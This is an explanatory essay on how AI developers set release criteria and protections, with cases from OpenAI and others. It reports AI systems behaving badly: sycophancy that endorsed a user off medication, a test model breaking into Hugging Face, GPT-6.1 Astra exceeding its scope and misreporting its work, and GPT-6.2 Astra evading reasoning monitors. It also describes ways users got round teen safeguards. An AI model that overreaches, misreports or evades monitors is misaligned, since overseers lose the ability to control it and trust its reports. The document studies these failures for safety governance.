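Defaults protect people who would never open a settings page. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that users automatically get stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT launches parental controls* says that the teenager can't change the parent's settings and that the parent gets a notice if the teenager unlinks the account.

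Some of these protections worked in Common Sense Media's tests. ChatGPT refused every explicit romantic or sexual role play. Other limits were easy to get around. A teenager could escape Quiet Hours by changing the time zone on the device. Parents could schedule Study Hours, when ChatGPT was supposed to guide students through homework instead of doing it for them. A student could turn off this guidance by deleting a short prefix from a message, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment the testers gave it. Test accounts registered as adults never moved to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13.

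Common Sense Media and OpenAI disagreed over a test of OpenAI's parent alerts. Common Sense Media linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and used them to hold explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. In weeks of separate testing, the organisation received four alerts, two of them hours or days late. OpenAI replied that alerts could take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that most of the testing might have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for longer than the three hours OpenAI mentioned.

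OpenAI's explanation could account for some of the missing alerts, but not for those on accounts that had been linked for more than three hours. Even where it applies, a parent who has just linked an account and sees no notice of the delay will reasonably assume that the alerts are on. OpenAI could fix this by showing on the screen when protection starts.

### Who should carry the burden

Supporters of warnings, confirmations and limits argue that a little friction protects people while leaving the decision with them. OpenAI, for instance, said that a button offering teenagers the answer to their homework gave them agency over how they learn. In 2025 the company also began moving emotional conversations to stricter models without telling users. Some adults called this paternalistic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT for teens*. Telling users about the switch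 and giving them a choice would have met part of their objection.

Critics answer that users often don't have this choice in practice. Resilient Cyber argues that human approval of an agent's commands is not working as a safety control. Common Sense Media says that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't adopt them. Anthropic gave a similar reason for changing Claude Code's default, saying that permission requests had placed the burden of review on users. It still holds users responsible for what its browser agent does.

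Designers have the strongest reason to ask users when users have information the system lacks and can act on it. A parent can read the strength on the bottle, so the chatbot should ask her for it. But she can't know that the search step fetched the adult leaflet, and a warning that the dose "may be inaccurate" would make her responsible for a fault that only the agency can repair. Such a warning may be reasonable while engineers repair the search. A teenager in crisis is in an even worse position, and protection should not depend on whether a parent linked an account beforehand.

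### Testing a device by its effects

To choose a device for the dosing screen, the agency could randomly assign parents to three versions and ask them to draw up coloured water. The results might look like this.

| Per 1,000 parents | No device | Warning with an "I understand" button | Question about the bottle's strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed the button or answered | – | 966 | 935 |
| Drew up the wrong dose | 80 | 76 | 30 |
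| Drew up the right dose | 900 | 890 | 905 |
| Gave up | 20 | 34 | 65 |

The warning did better than the question when measured by clicks. But it prevented only four wrong doses, and chance alone would typically move that difference by about 12. The question prevented 50 wrong doses, with no loss of correct ones. It also led 45 more parents to give up, so the agency has to find out what they did next. The question succeeded if they rang a pharmacist, but if they guessed and half guessed wrong, they would add about 22 wrong doses and cut the benefit nearly in half.

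A single session can't reveal habituation. The agency should repeat the test with people who have used the chatbot for weeks, and occasionally show them a case where the obvious answer is wrong, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. The researchers should correct the errors afterwards, as in any study that conceals them.

To test a break reminder, a developer can withhold it from a random half of eligible users and compare the two groups' total use across all chats over the following days. Time spent is only a stand-in for wellbeing, so some users should also answer questions about sleep and time with friends. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) measured loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use with standard scales that would suit such a study. The developer should also ask whether the reminder interrupted useful work,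 such as revising for an exam.

Crisis protections need more careful testing, because withholding them from real users could lead to a death. Testers can instead use written scenarios and simulated accounts, and check how quickly an alert reaches a parent who has agreed to take part. Chatbots also should not ask for feedback in crisis conversations. During one simulated psychotic episode, ChatGPT interrupted Common Sense Media's tester to ask which of two replies they preferred.

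## Setting the bar for release and deciding who applies it

Once the health agency has tested its chatbot and its screens, it has to judge whether the results are good enough for release. A release criterion is the written condition that a system must meet before it goes to users. For the dosing feature, it might read, "On our standard questions, the chatbot gives a wrong dose less than once in 1,000 conversations, at 95% confidence." The agency also has to name the person who decides whether the chatbot has met the criterion.

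### Writing the criterion before the results

A team that already has its results can usually find some measure on which the system passes. It can leave out reworded questions, count only first replies, or drop a topic that now seems unfair, and each choice may be defensible. Suppose a faulty version has a 20% chance of passing each of five such measures. If the measures were independent, the chance of passing at least one would be 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Real measures overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still above 20%.

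Writing the criterion first also lets the team work out how much testing it needs. By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. If a team ran 300 trials and then chose this limit, even a result with no failures would not meet it.

The criterion should specify what happens if a result is missing, because otherwise a system could pass simply because a test wasn't run. It should also specify who may change it. If testing shows that the criterion was wrong, for instance because it left out an unexpected harm, the team should tighten it. Loosening it after a bad result deserves more suspicion. For any change, the team should record the old and new limits, the reason and who approved it.

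The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code must describe and justify their criteria for acceptable risk in a framework document, and confirm that document at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. This prevents a company from setting its criteria on launch day, but it may already have most of its test results when it confirms the document.

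### Four kinds of criterion

A fixed threshold is a limit on a measured result. A "no worse" rule compares the new version with the one it would replace. A test of added risk, often called marginal risk, compares what people can do using the product with what they could already do without it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

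The first three can lead to opposite decisions about the same product. Suppose the agency sets a fixed limit of 10 wrong doses per 10,000 conversations and also knows how often parents get a dose wrong when they use a search engine instead.

| Wrong doses per 10,000: new version / current version / search engine | Fixed limit of 10 | No worse than the current version | No added risk over a search engine |
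|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 2 / 5 | Release | Don't release | Don't release |
| 20 / 30 / 15 | Don't release | Release | Don't release |
| 20 / 15 / 25 | Don't release | Don't release | Release |

A fixed threshold is easy to check, and the team can't weaken it by pointing to a bad predecessor or alternative. But it lets a product get worse as long as the product stays under the limit, and it applies only to the test the team set it for. If the red team's instructions or the automated grader change, the same score no longer reflects the same level of safety.

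The "no worse" rule lets an organisation replace a bad version with a less bad one, even if the new version would still fail a fixed limit. It suits products that change every few weeks, but small losses can accumulate. If the tests can miss increases of up to 10% in the failure rate, ten releases could multiply that rate by 2.6. The team can prevent this by comparing every version with the same early one.

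Large developers use relative tests mostly to decide how much checking a new version needs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, does not require the company to update its safety report on a model if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". This is a reasonable way to save work, but a change that nobody expects to matter may then get a lighter review.

A test of added risk permits a dangerous product if people can easily get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This makes sense for a chatbot that repeats what is in every library. But the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is whatever is on sale today, each risky release makes the next one look less risky. The two largest developers avoid this in their thresholds for biological weapons by using an older baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares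 it with a world without generative AI. Both also let their decision-makers consider competitors' current models when judging safeguards.

### How a safety case works

A safety case has no column in the table because it doesn't depend on a single number. A version with 20 wrong doses per 10,000 could pass if only pharmacists can use it and a study shows that they catch nearly all the errors, while a version with 2 could fail because nobody has tested long conversations.

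The agency might claim that parents can use the dosing feature safely at home. That claim depends on three smaller ones: the chatbot shows the right dose, parents measure the dose it shows, and the agency will notice and switch the feature off if either stops being true. A model test supports the first, a user study the second, and a rehearsal of the shutdown the third. If each claim is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is only 86%.

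Backup safeguards can reduce the number of attacks that succeed, but they help less when the same attacks get past all of them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists claims that could each show that malicious users won't cause a disaster, including that these users can't get the dangerous ability out of the model, that monitoring would stop them in time, and that only trustworthy people have access. If 10% of attackers get past the model's refusals and monitoring misses 10% of those, 1% succeed. But if the same disguise gets a request past both the refusals and the monitoring, the share could be close to 10%.

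OpenAI suggests ways to measure each claim, such as how much effort red-teamers need to break a safeguard, how long the company takes to close a newly discovered loophole, and how many accounts a tester can open without detection. These measures make the safety case easier to challenge. A safety case needs capable critics because its writers can argue persuasively about the dangers they thought of and leave out the rest.

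OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal it has not reached. The company called them "an aspirational north star" in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. It said they were difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

### OpenAI's thresholds and the people who apply them

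OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* mainly sets fixed thresholds, with something like a safety case for models that cross them. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm from a wrong dose of fever syrup is far below that level, so a product team needs other criteria for most of its findings.

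The framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI has committed not to release a model at High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a model at Critical, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development.

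The decision then goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it set in advance.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or outside assessment.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how harm could occur, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work, and what risk remains.
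4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes better ones or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it.

Scores alone don't decide the outcome at any step, because the advisory group also considers how sound the tests were. This flexibility can make decisions more cautious. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. But a less cautious group could use the same flexibility to explain away a bad score.

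The advisory group has influence but no veto. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. This arrangement makes one identifiable person responsible for each release and prevents a committee from avoiding a hard choice by postponing it. But the person who accepts the risk also answers for the company's growth. Only the board can overrule that person, and it relies on information from management and the committee's own inquiries.

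Leadership also decides how many people do the underlying work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

A review just before public release can come too late. In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In August, the company announced that it was rewriting its safety framework, partly in response to the break-in and partly because its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training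 runs, which requires about 20% more computing.

In its November account of the path from training to release, OpenAI describes different safeguards for each stage. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). For internal deployment, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misbehaviour at scale. A company needs a criterion for internal use before its employees start relying on the model, which may be months before anyone sets a launch date.

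### Google DeepMind and the European code

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from levels of ability. At its critical levels, a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. The April 2026 version added lower "tracked" levels for significant harm. Alert thresholds are meant to warn the company before a model reaches a critical level.

A model below every level counts as acceptable for release. If a model is above a level, reviewers judge the risk that remains after safeguards. They consider how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, what other public models can do, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. If the model has reached a critical level, the review must include a safety case. A small release to trusted testers may go ahead without a full assessment of the model's abilities if the reviewers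 accept the risk.

Google DeepMind uses three of the four criteria in one process. A fixed threshold triggers the review, added risk is one consideration in it, and a safety case covers the most dangerous abilities. The company acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" and that it balances safety with innovation, so two careful reviewers could reach different decisions about the same model.

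It therefore matters who the reviewers are. OpenAI names an advisory group, a final decision-maker and a board committee. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", without saying who sits on it or who can overrule it. The Substack article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the new version an improvement overall but calls its governance section thin and says it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

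The European code requires companies that sign it to decide whether to proceed with a model based on its risks, but lets them set the bar for acceptable risk. They identify the model's risks, analyse each one, and determine whether the risks are acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and start again from the first step. They must also state in advance which safeguards each level of risk would require, and estimate when a model will exceed the highest level reached so far.

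A company could satisfy this process with a lenient bar if it could justify it, but an explicit criterion still gives regulators something to question. To apply the code, OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. Other organisations could list such conditions with little effort. For example, the health agency might write that its approval lapses if the manufacturer changes the strength of the syrup.

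The code was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations. Both the code and the company frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, concern large-scale risks, and none of them was designed to catch a chatbot that agrees with its users too much.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. Ten days later, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people to please them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the team, which had good test results, released the update despite a warning.

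The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, the developer scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

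For example, suppose a frank reply scores 0.90 on the main signal and 0.50 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.70 and 0.95. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank reply has the higher total, 0.82 to 0.75. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.80 to 0.74, so training favours flattery even though neither signal has changed.

OpenAI then had three kinds of evidence about the finished update. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared tasks before users see it, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of users, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

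A fourth kind of evidence was missing, because OpenAI had no release evaluation that tracked sycophancy and had not asked its testers to look for it. Yet employees had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company's written rules for the model already included "don't be sycophantic", as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points out.

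The company had to choose between the numbers and the testers' unease, and it chose the numbers. It later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted ChatGPT replies that were much worse than flattery. According to Georgetown Law, one user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. It answered, "I’m proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even if such replies were rare, many people could have received them.

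By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began returning users to the earlier version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

Before the rollback, the safety evaluations that could block an OpenAI launch were mostly about malicious users. OpenAI used tests of problems such as deception more to track progress. After the rollback, it promised to treat faults in behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, gave hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early trial for interested users. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle,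 and it promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations.

Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent verification. Georgetown Law was also still asking who had approved the update and what score the model had needed for release. The promised changes are sensible, but the public evidence for them comes mostly from OpenAI.

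A stricter threshold would not have prevented the launch, because OpenAI had no sycophancy score to apply it to. A "no worse" rule would have failed for the same reason, and the new version looked better on the measures OpenAI did have. A safety case might have exposed the gap, because someone would have had to write down the claim that the model doesn't reinforce delusions and then look for evidence. That would have worked only if the people writing the safety case had thought of the danger, but OpenAI's employees had already been discussing it.

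### When a tester's unease should outweigh good numbers

The testers' unease became public because the update went wrong, so this case alone doesn't show that companies should trust their testers' instincts. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account gives no figure for how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. If testers object to half of all harmless changes, a company that always listens to them will hold back half of the updates it could safely release.

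The value of a warning depends on how much more often it comes before a real fault than before a harmless change. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 70% of the faulty ones and 20% of the others. After a warning, the chance of a serious fault is

(0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 16%

The update is still probably fine, but a delay that would reveal any fault is worthwhile if releasing a faulty update would do more than about six times as much damage as the delay. A faulty update to a chatbot that people ask about their medication could easily do that much more damage than a delay of a few days.

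Good results should change this estimate only if they measure what worries the tester. If users like flattering updates as much as sound ones, a positive A/B test leaves the chance of a fault at 16%, however many people take part. But if 95% of sound updates and 20% of faulty ones pass a test for sycophancy, a pass reduces the chance to about 4%, and the company could then reasonably overrule the tester.

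A vague feeling is also hard to act on, so the team should turn it into something others can check. For example, "It feels off" might become "It praises people for decisions that could hurt them." Testers should write down their impressions before they see the A/B results, because after seeing good numbers they may decide they imagined the problem. Each tester should do this separately, include the conversation that caused the concern, and predict what will go wrong.

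The team can test that prediction within days. It could show testers 20 pairs of replies, each with one reply from each version in random order, and ask which is more flattering. If the versions were equally flattering, testers would choose the new one 15 or more times only about 2% of the time. The team could then write 200 messages in which users announce dangerous plans and send them to both versions. If the old version endorses 10% of the plans and the new one 20%, the difference is nearly three times its standard error. For sycophancy, OpenAI could have built on public test sets that already existed.

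Whoever makes the decision should set a deadline for resolving the concern, such as three working days, so that it isn't forgotten and can't block a release forever. If the tests don't settle it by then, the decision-maker can delay again or release, but has to write down why. Over time, these records also show whose warnings tend to be right and about what, which would allow real percentages to replace the invented ones above.

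### One chatbot under two criteria

Suppose the health agency has a new version of its chatbot and four results to consider, but one is missing and another conflicts with the rest. The agency wrote two possible criteria beforehand. Under the first, the chatbot must give fewer than 1 wrong dose in 1,000 test conversations, at 95% confidence, in each language, and no more than 2% of parents in a user study may draw up a wrong dose. Under the second, the new version must be no worse than the current one on any measure. Both criteria count a missing result as a failure and require testing any written objection from a pharmacist.

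| Result | New version | Current version | Fixed limits | No worse than the current version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses in English test conversations | 0 of 4,000 | 6 of 4,000 | Pass | Pass |
| Parents who drew up a wrong dose, English only | 15 of 600 (2.5%) | 30 of 600 (5%) | Fail | Pass |
| Wrong doses in Polish test conversations | Not tested | 5 of 4,000 | No pass | No pass |
| Pharmacists' impressions | 3 of 5 find it too reassuring about sick children | No such concern | Wait for a test | Wait for a test |
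| **Decision** | | | **Don't release** | **Release in English if the test finds no problem, but not in Polish** |

Both criteria keep the new version from Polish speakers because the agency hasn't tested it in Polish. The agency may have made a change that works only in English, and it can't tell without running the test. The missing result would be easy to overlook because the new version did so well in English.

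The pharmacists could be right even though the two English results look excellent. Every child in the user study had a simple fever, so a chatbot that was too reassuring about serious symptoms could still have done well. The agency writes 200 descriptions of children who need a doctor and gives them to both versions. Under the fixed limits, it also has to set a limit for this measure before it sees the results. If the new version fails to recommend a doctor in 14 cases and the current one in 4, the pharmacists were probably right, and the engineers have more work to do. If both versions fail in 4 cases, the English release can go ahead under the second criterion, although 200 cases can't rule out a small difference.

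The fixed limits block a version that would halve the number of parents who draw up a wrong dose, so parents keep using the worse one. The agency may not have intended this. The current version also fails the limits, so to be consistent the agency would have to suspend the dosing feature altogether. Suspending it would be right if parents could easily ring a pharmacist, but not if most of them would guess the dose instead.

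The "no worse" rule gets the safer version to English-speaking parents sooner, but it would also let the agency leave the error rate at 2.5% for years. To avoid both the delay and the lasting error rate, the agency can compare versions to decide which one parents use now, and use the fixed limit to decide whether to offer doses at all. If the agency keeps the feature running above the limit, a named person has to approve that risk and set a date by which the chatbot must meet the limit.

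## Releasing in stages, limiting, delaying or withdrawing

The health agency now has a version of its chatbot that may suit English-speaking parents, but nobody has tested it in Polish. The agency can give the new version to English-speaking parents and keep Polish-speaking parents on the old one. This kind of partial release is possible with a hosted system, which runs on the provider's own computers, because the provider can show different versions to different people and change them overnight.

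| Choice | Result that supports it | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Release in stages | The system met its criterion, but behaviour in real use is still uncertain | One failure would be grave, or nobody would notice it |
| Limit access | The system has a dangerous ability that some people need for good reasons | The provider can't tell those people from the rest |
| Hold back a feature | The failures come from one function, and the product works without it | Users can get the same function out of another part of the product |
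| Delay | A safeguard or test result is missing, and the team knows how to get it | Waiting leaves users with something worse and produces no new evidence |
| Cancel | The fault is in the model's general behaviour, so a repair means training a different model | The team could have switched off the faulty part |
| Withdraw | Real use reveals a serious harm that the tests missed | Users have nothing safer to turn to |

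### How a staged release works

In a staged release, progressively larger groups of users receive the system, and someone decides before each step whether to expand. The agency might start with its own staff and pharmacists, then move to 1%, 10%, 50% and finally all of its users. Its users have about 20,000 conversations a week about children's medicines. Suppose each public stage lasts a week, and the new version gives a dangerous dose in 1 in 5,000 conversations.

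| Share of users | Conversations that week | Expected dangerous doses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 50% | 10,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 100% | 20,000 | 4 | 98% |

The agency has a 64% chance of getting through the first two stages without a dangerous dose. If it notices only half of the dangerous doses, the chance of seeing none rises to 80%. Two weeks with no dangerous doses seen would therefore provide very little evidence about a fault this rare.

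A staged release limits the harm from common faults and still reveals them. If a mistake in the update caused a dangerous dose in 5% of conversations, there would be about 10 such conversations in the first week instead of 1,000, and the agency would almost certainly see at least one.

A longer stage can find rarer faults. By the rule of three, the agency would need 15,000 conversations without a fault to rule out a fault rate above 1 in 5,000, which would take seven and a half weeks with 10% of users. It should calculate this before it sets the timetable. If the stage can't be long enough, the evidence has to come from tests before release.

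Some harms appear late, however many people take part. Parents may check the first few answers against the bottle but stop after a month. Attackers may need weeks to find a trick that works. The first users may also be unusual, since staff know the product and volunteers tend to like new technology. The agency should therefore choose people at random once it moves beyond its own staff. Even then, an early stage will include very few people from small groups. If Polish speakers account for 1% of conversations, the first public week would include about two conversations with them.

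### Stopping rules

Dangerous doses are too rare to guide week-to-week decisions, so the agency needs more common signs that tend to rise with them. It could count how often parents press a "this looks wrong" button or ring the pharmacist line after a chat, and have a pharmacist read a random sample of conversations. It should compare these figures with those from the same week for parents still using the old version, so that it doesn't mistake the effects of a flu outbreak for a fault in the software.

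Suppose parents press the button in 2% of conversations with the old version. In the 10% stage, an equally good new version would produce about 40 presses in 2,000 conversations. The agency decides beforehand to stop at 55, a limit that an equally good version would reach by chance only about 1% of the time. A version that doubled the rate would almost certainly reach it, but one that raised the rate to 2.5% would do so only about a quarter of the time. A lower limit would catch more of these small increases, but it would also stop more versions that are as good as the old one.

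The rule must also include how often staff check. If they test each day's count separately for two weeks, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, they will stop a sound version about 13% of the time, and may then start to ignore the rule.

For the most serious harms, the agency shouldn't wait for several cases before acting. One confirmed dangerous dose can be enough to stop the release from expanding while a pharmacist and an engineer investigate. After a second case with the same cause, the agency could return everyone to the old version. It should write these rules down before the first stage, because by the third week people will have announced the launch and will start to count 56 presses as 54, dismissing two as accidents.

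Pausing a release should be easier than resuming it. Whoever is on duty could be allowed to pause it without asking anyone, while resuming it would need the agreement of the product lead and the pharmacist. If a pause turns out to be needless, users go without a better product for a day or two. If the 5% fault had reached every user, a day waiting for a manager's approval would have meant about 140 more dangerous doses.

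A fast rollout can leave no time for any of this. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, for instance, reached all users within two days, before the company recognised the problem.

Since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment. As access widens, OpenAI relies less on containment and more on the model's good behaviour, so it needs better evidence of that behaviour at each step.

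### Why nobody can recall released weights

A stopping rule works only while the provider can still switch the system off. A developer loses that power when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download them and run the model on their own computer. The developer can't see what people do with these copies, add a classifier to them or change their instructions. Users can also train the model further, which may remove its refusals. If the developer later deletes the weights from its website, people who have already downloaded them can keep using the model.

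A developer can hardly release model weights in stages, since one person in the first group can pass the file to everyone else. The developer can, however, offer the same model as a hosted service first and learn from how people use it. It can also give testers a copy, ask them to train away the refusals, and measure what the model can do then. The testers' results matter more for the decision to release the weights, because an attacker will be able to train away the refusals too.

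In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years, days before the planned launch. In an announcement reproduced in PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and didn't know how long that would take. It was the second delay that summer, and developers who wanted to run the model themselves had to wait. Altman reported no failed test, so outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had found a problem or hadn't finished testing.

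An unfinished test is a good enough reason to delay publishing a model's weights. If a bad result arrives a week after launch, the developer can still repair or roll back a hosted chatbot, but can only issue a warning about weights it has already published.

### Astra's limited release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the test results behind this decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In an expert-led assessment, it also escaped the protections of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.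 OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

The company then had to show that its safeguards were strong enough. When testers used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. That helps explain why OpenAI didn't rely on refusals alone. Classifiers and monitoring may stop a request that the model accepts.

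Astra might also attack something without anyone asking it to. To test for this, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and planted tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit on Astra's rate.

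The company decided to offer Astra widely with strict safeguards, and to allow its use for advanced security work first by a group of testers and later through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defenders. To reach that point, it had delayed parts of Astra's development and paused some training for two weeks. It warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious link to security. The limits may also reduce its sales in defensive cybersecurity, which Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI sees as a critical source of revenue.

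*Path to Astra* doesn't state how large the first group is, what OpenAI monitors while the group works, or which results would lead OpenAI to admit more people or stop. The plan may follow written rules, but outsiders can't distinguish it from a small launch that will grow when enough customers ask.

Developers have chosen such groups in two ways. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, while OpenAI let people apply for access and unlocked more powerful abilities for those who passed stricter identity checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The risk of misuse grows with the size of the group. If 1 in 1,000 approved organisations would misuse the model, a group of 40 has a 4% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 5,000 would probably include about five. But 5,000 defenders can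 repair many more flaws than 40, and organisations left out of the small group, such as hospitals, face the same attackers as those in it.

Limiting a release to a small group is often temporary. Anthropic released a version of Mythos to the public several months after saying it would not, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*. In the meantime, the selected organisations could use the model to look for flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

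### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but announced in late September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

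Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the tests. The model could continue a task without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that might be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing tasks. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "laziness", where it gives up when it meets an obstacle.

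Laziness and overreach are hard to separate because both depend on how persistent the model is. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a report, and the agent has no permission to open one of the files. A lazy agent leaves the report half finished, while an overreaching one finds a colleague's password and uses it. The user wants an agent that asks for permission, but training that rewards finished reports will not produce one unless it also penalises using the stolen password.

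Misreporting is the harder fault to handle in a release decision, because a staged release depends on seeing failures while few people are exposed to them. If an agent uses the password and then reports that it had access all along, the user sees no reason to complain, and complaints stay low. OpenAI did not give this as its reason, but it is a good argument for withholding such a model from all users instead of starting with 1% of them.

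Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, called OpenAI's decision a delay, while Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* called it a cancellation. Both were partly right, because OpenAI gave up that version but kept the base model, the product of the first and longest phase of training. It said it would look for the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. The result would be a different model, which would need its own tests.

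OpenAI released that model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the previous one (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). By cancelling the earlier release, the company lost its October launch and several weeks of sales of an improved product, though customers still had GPT-6 Astra.

Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the *Journal* did not name them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Without the scores, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model narrowly missed the safety standard or fell far short of it.

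The replacement still left some doubts. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes the findings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most evaluations of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, which resembles one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

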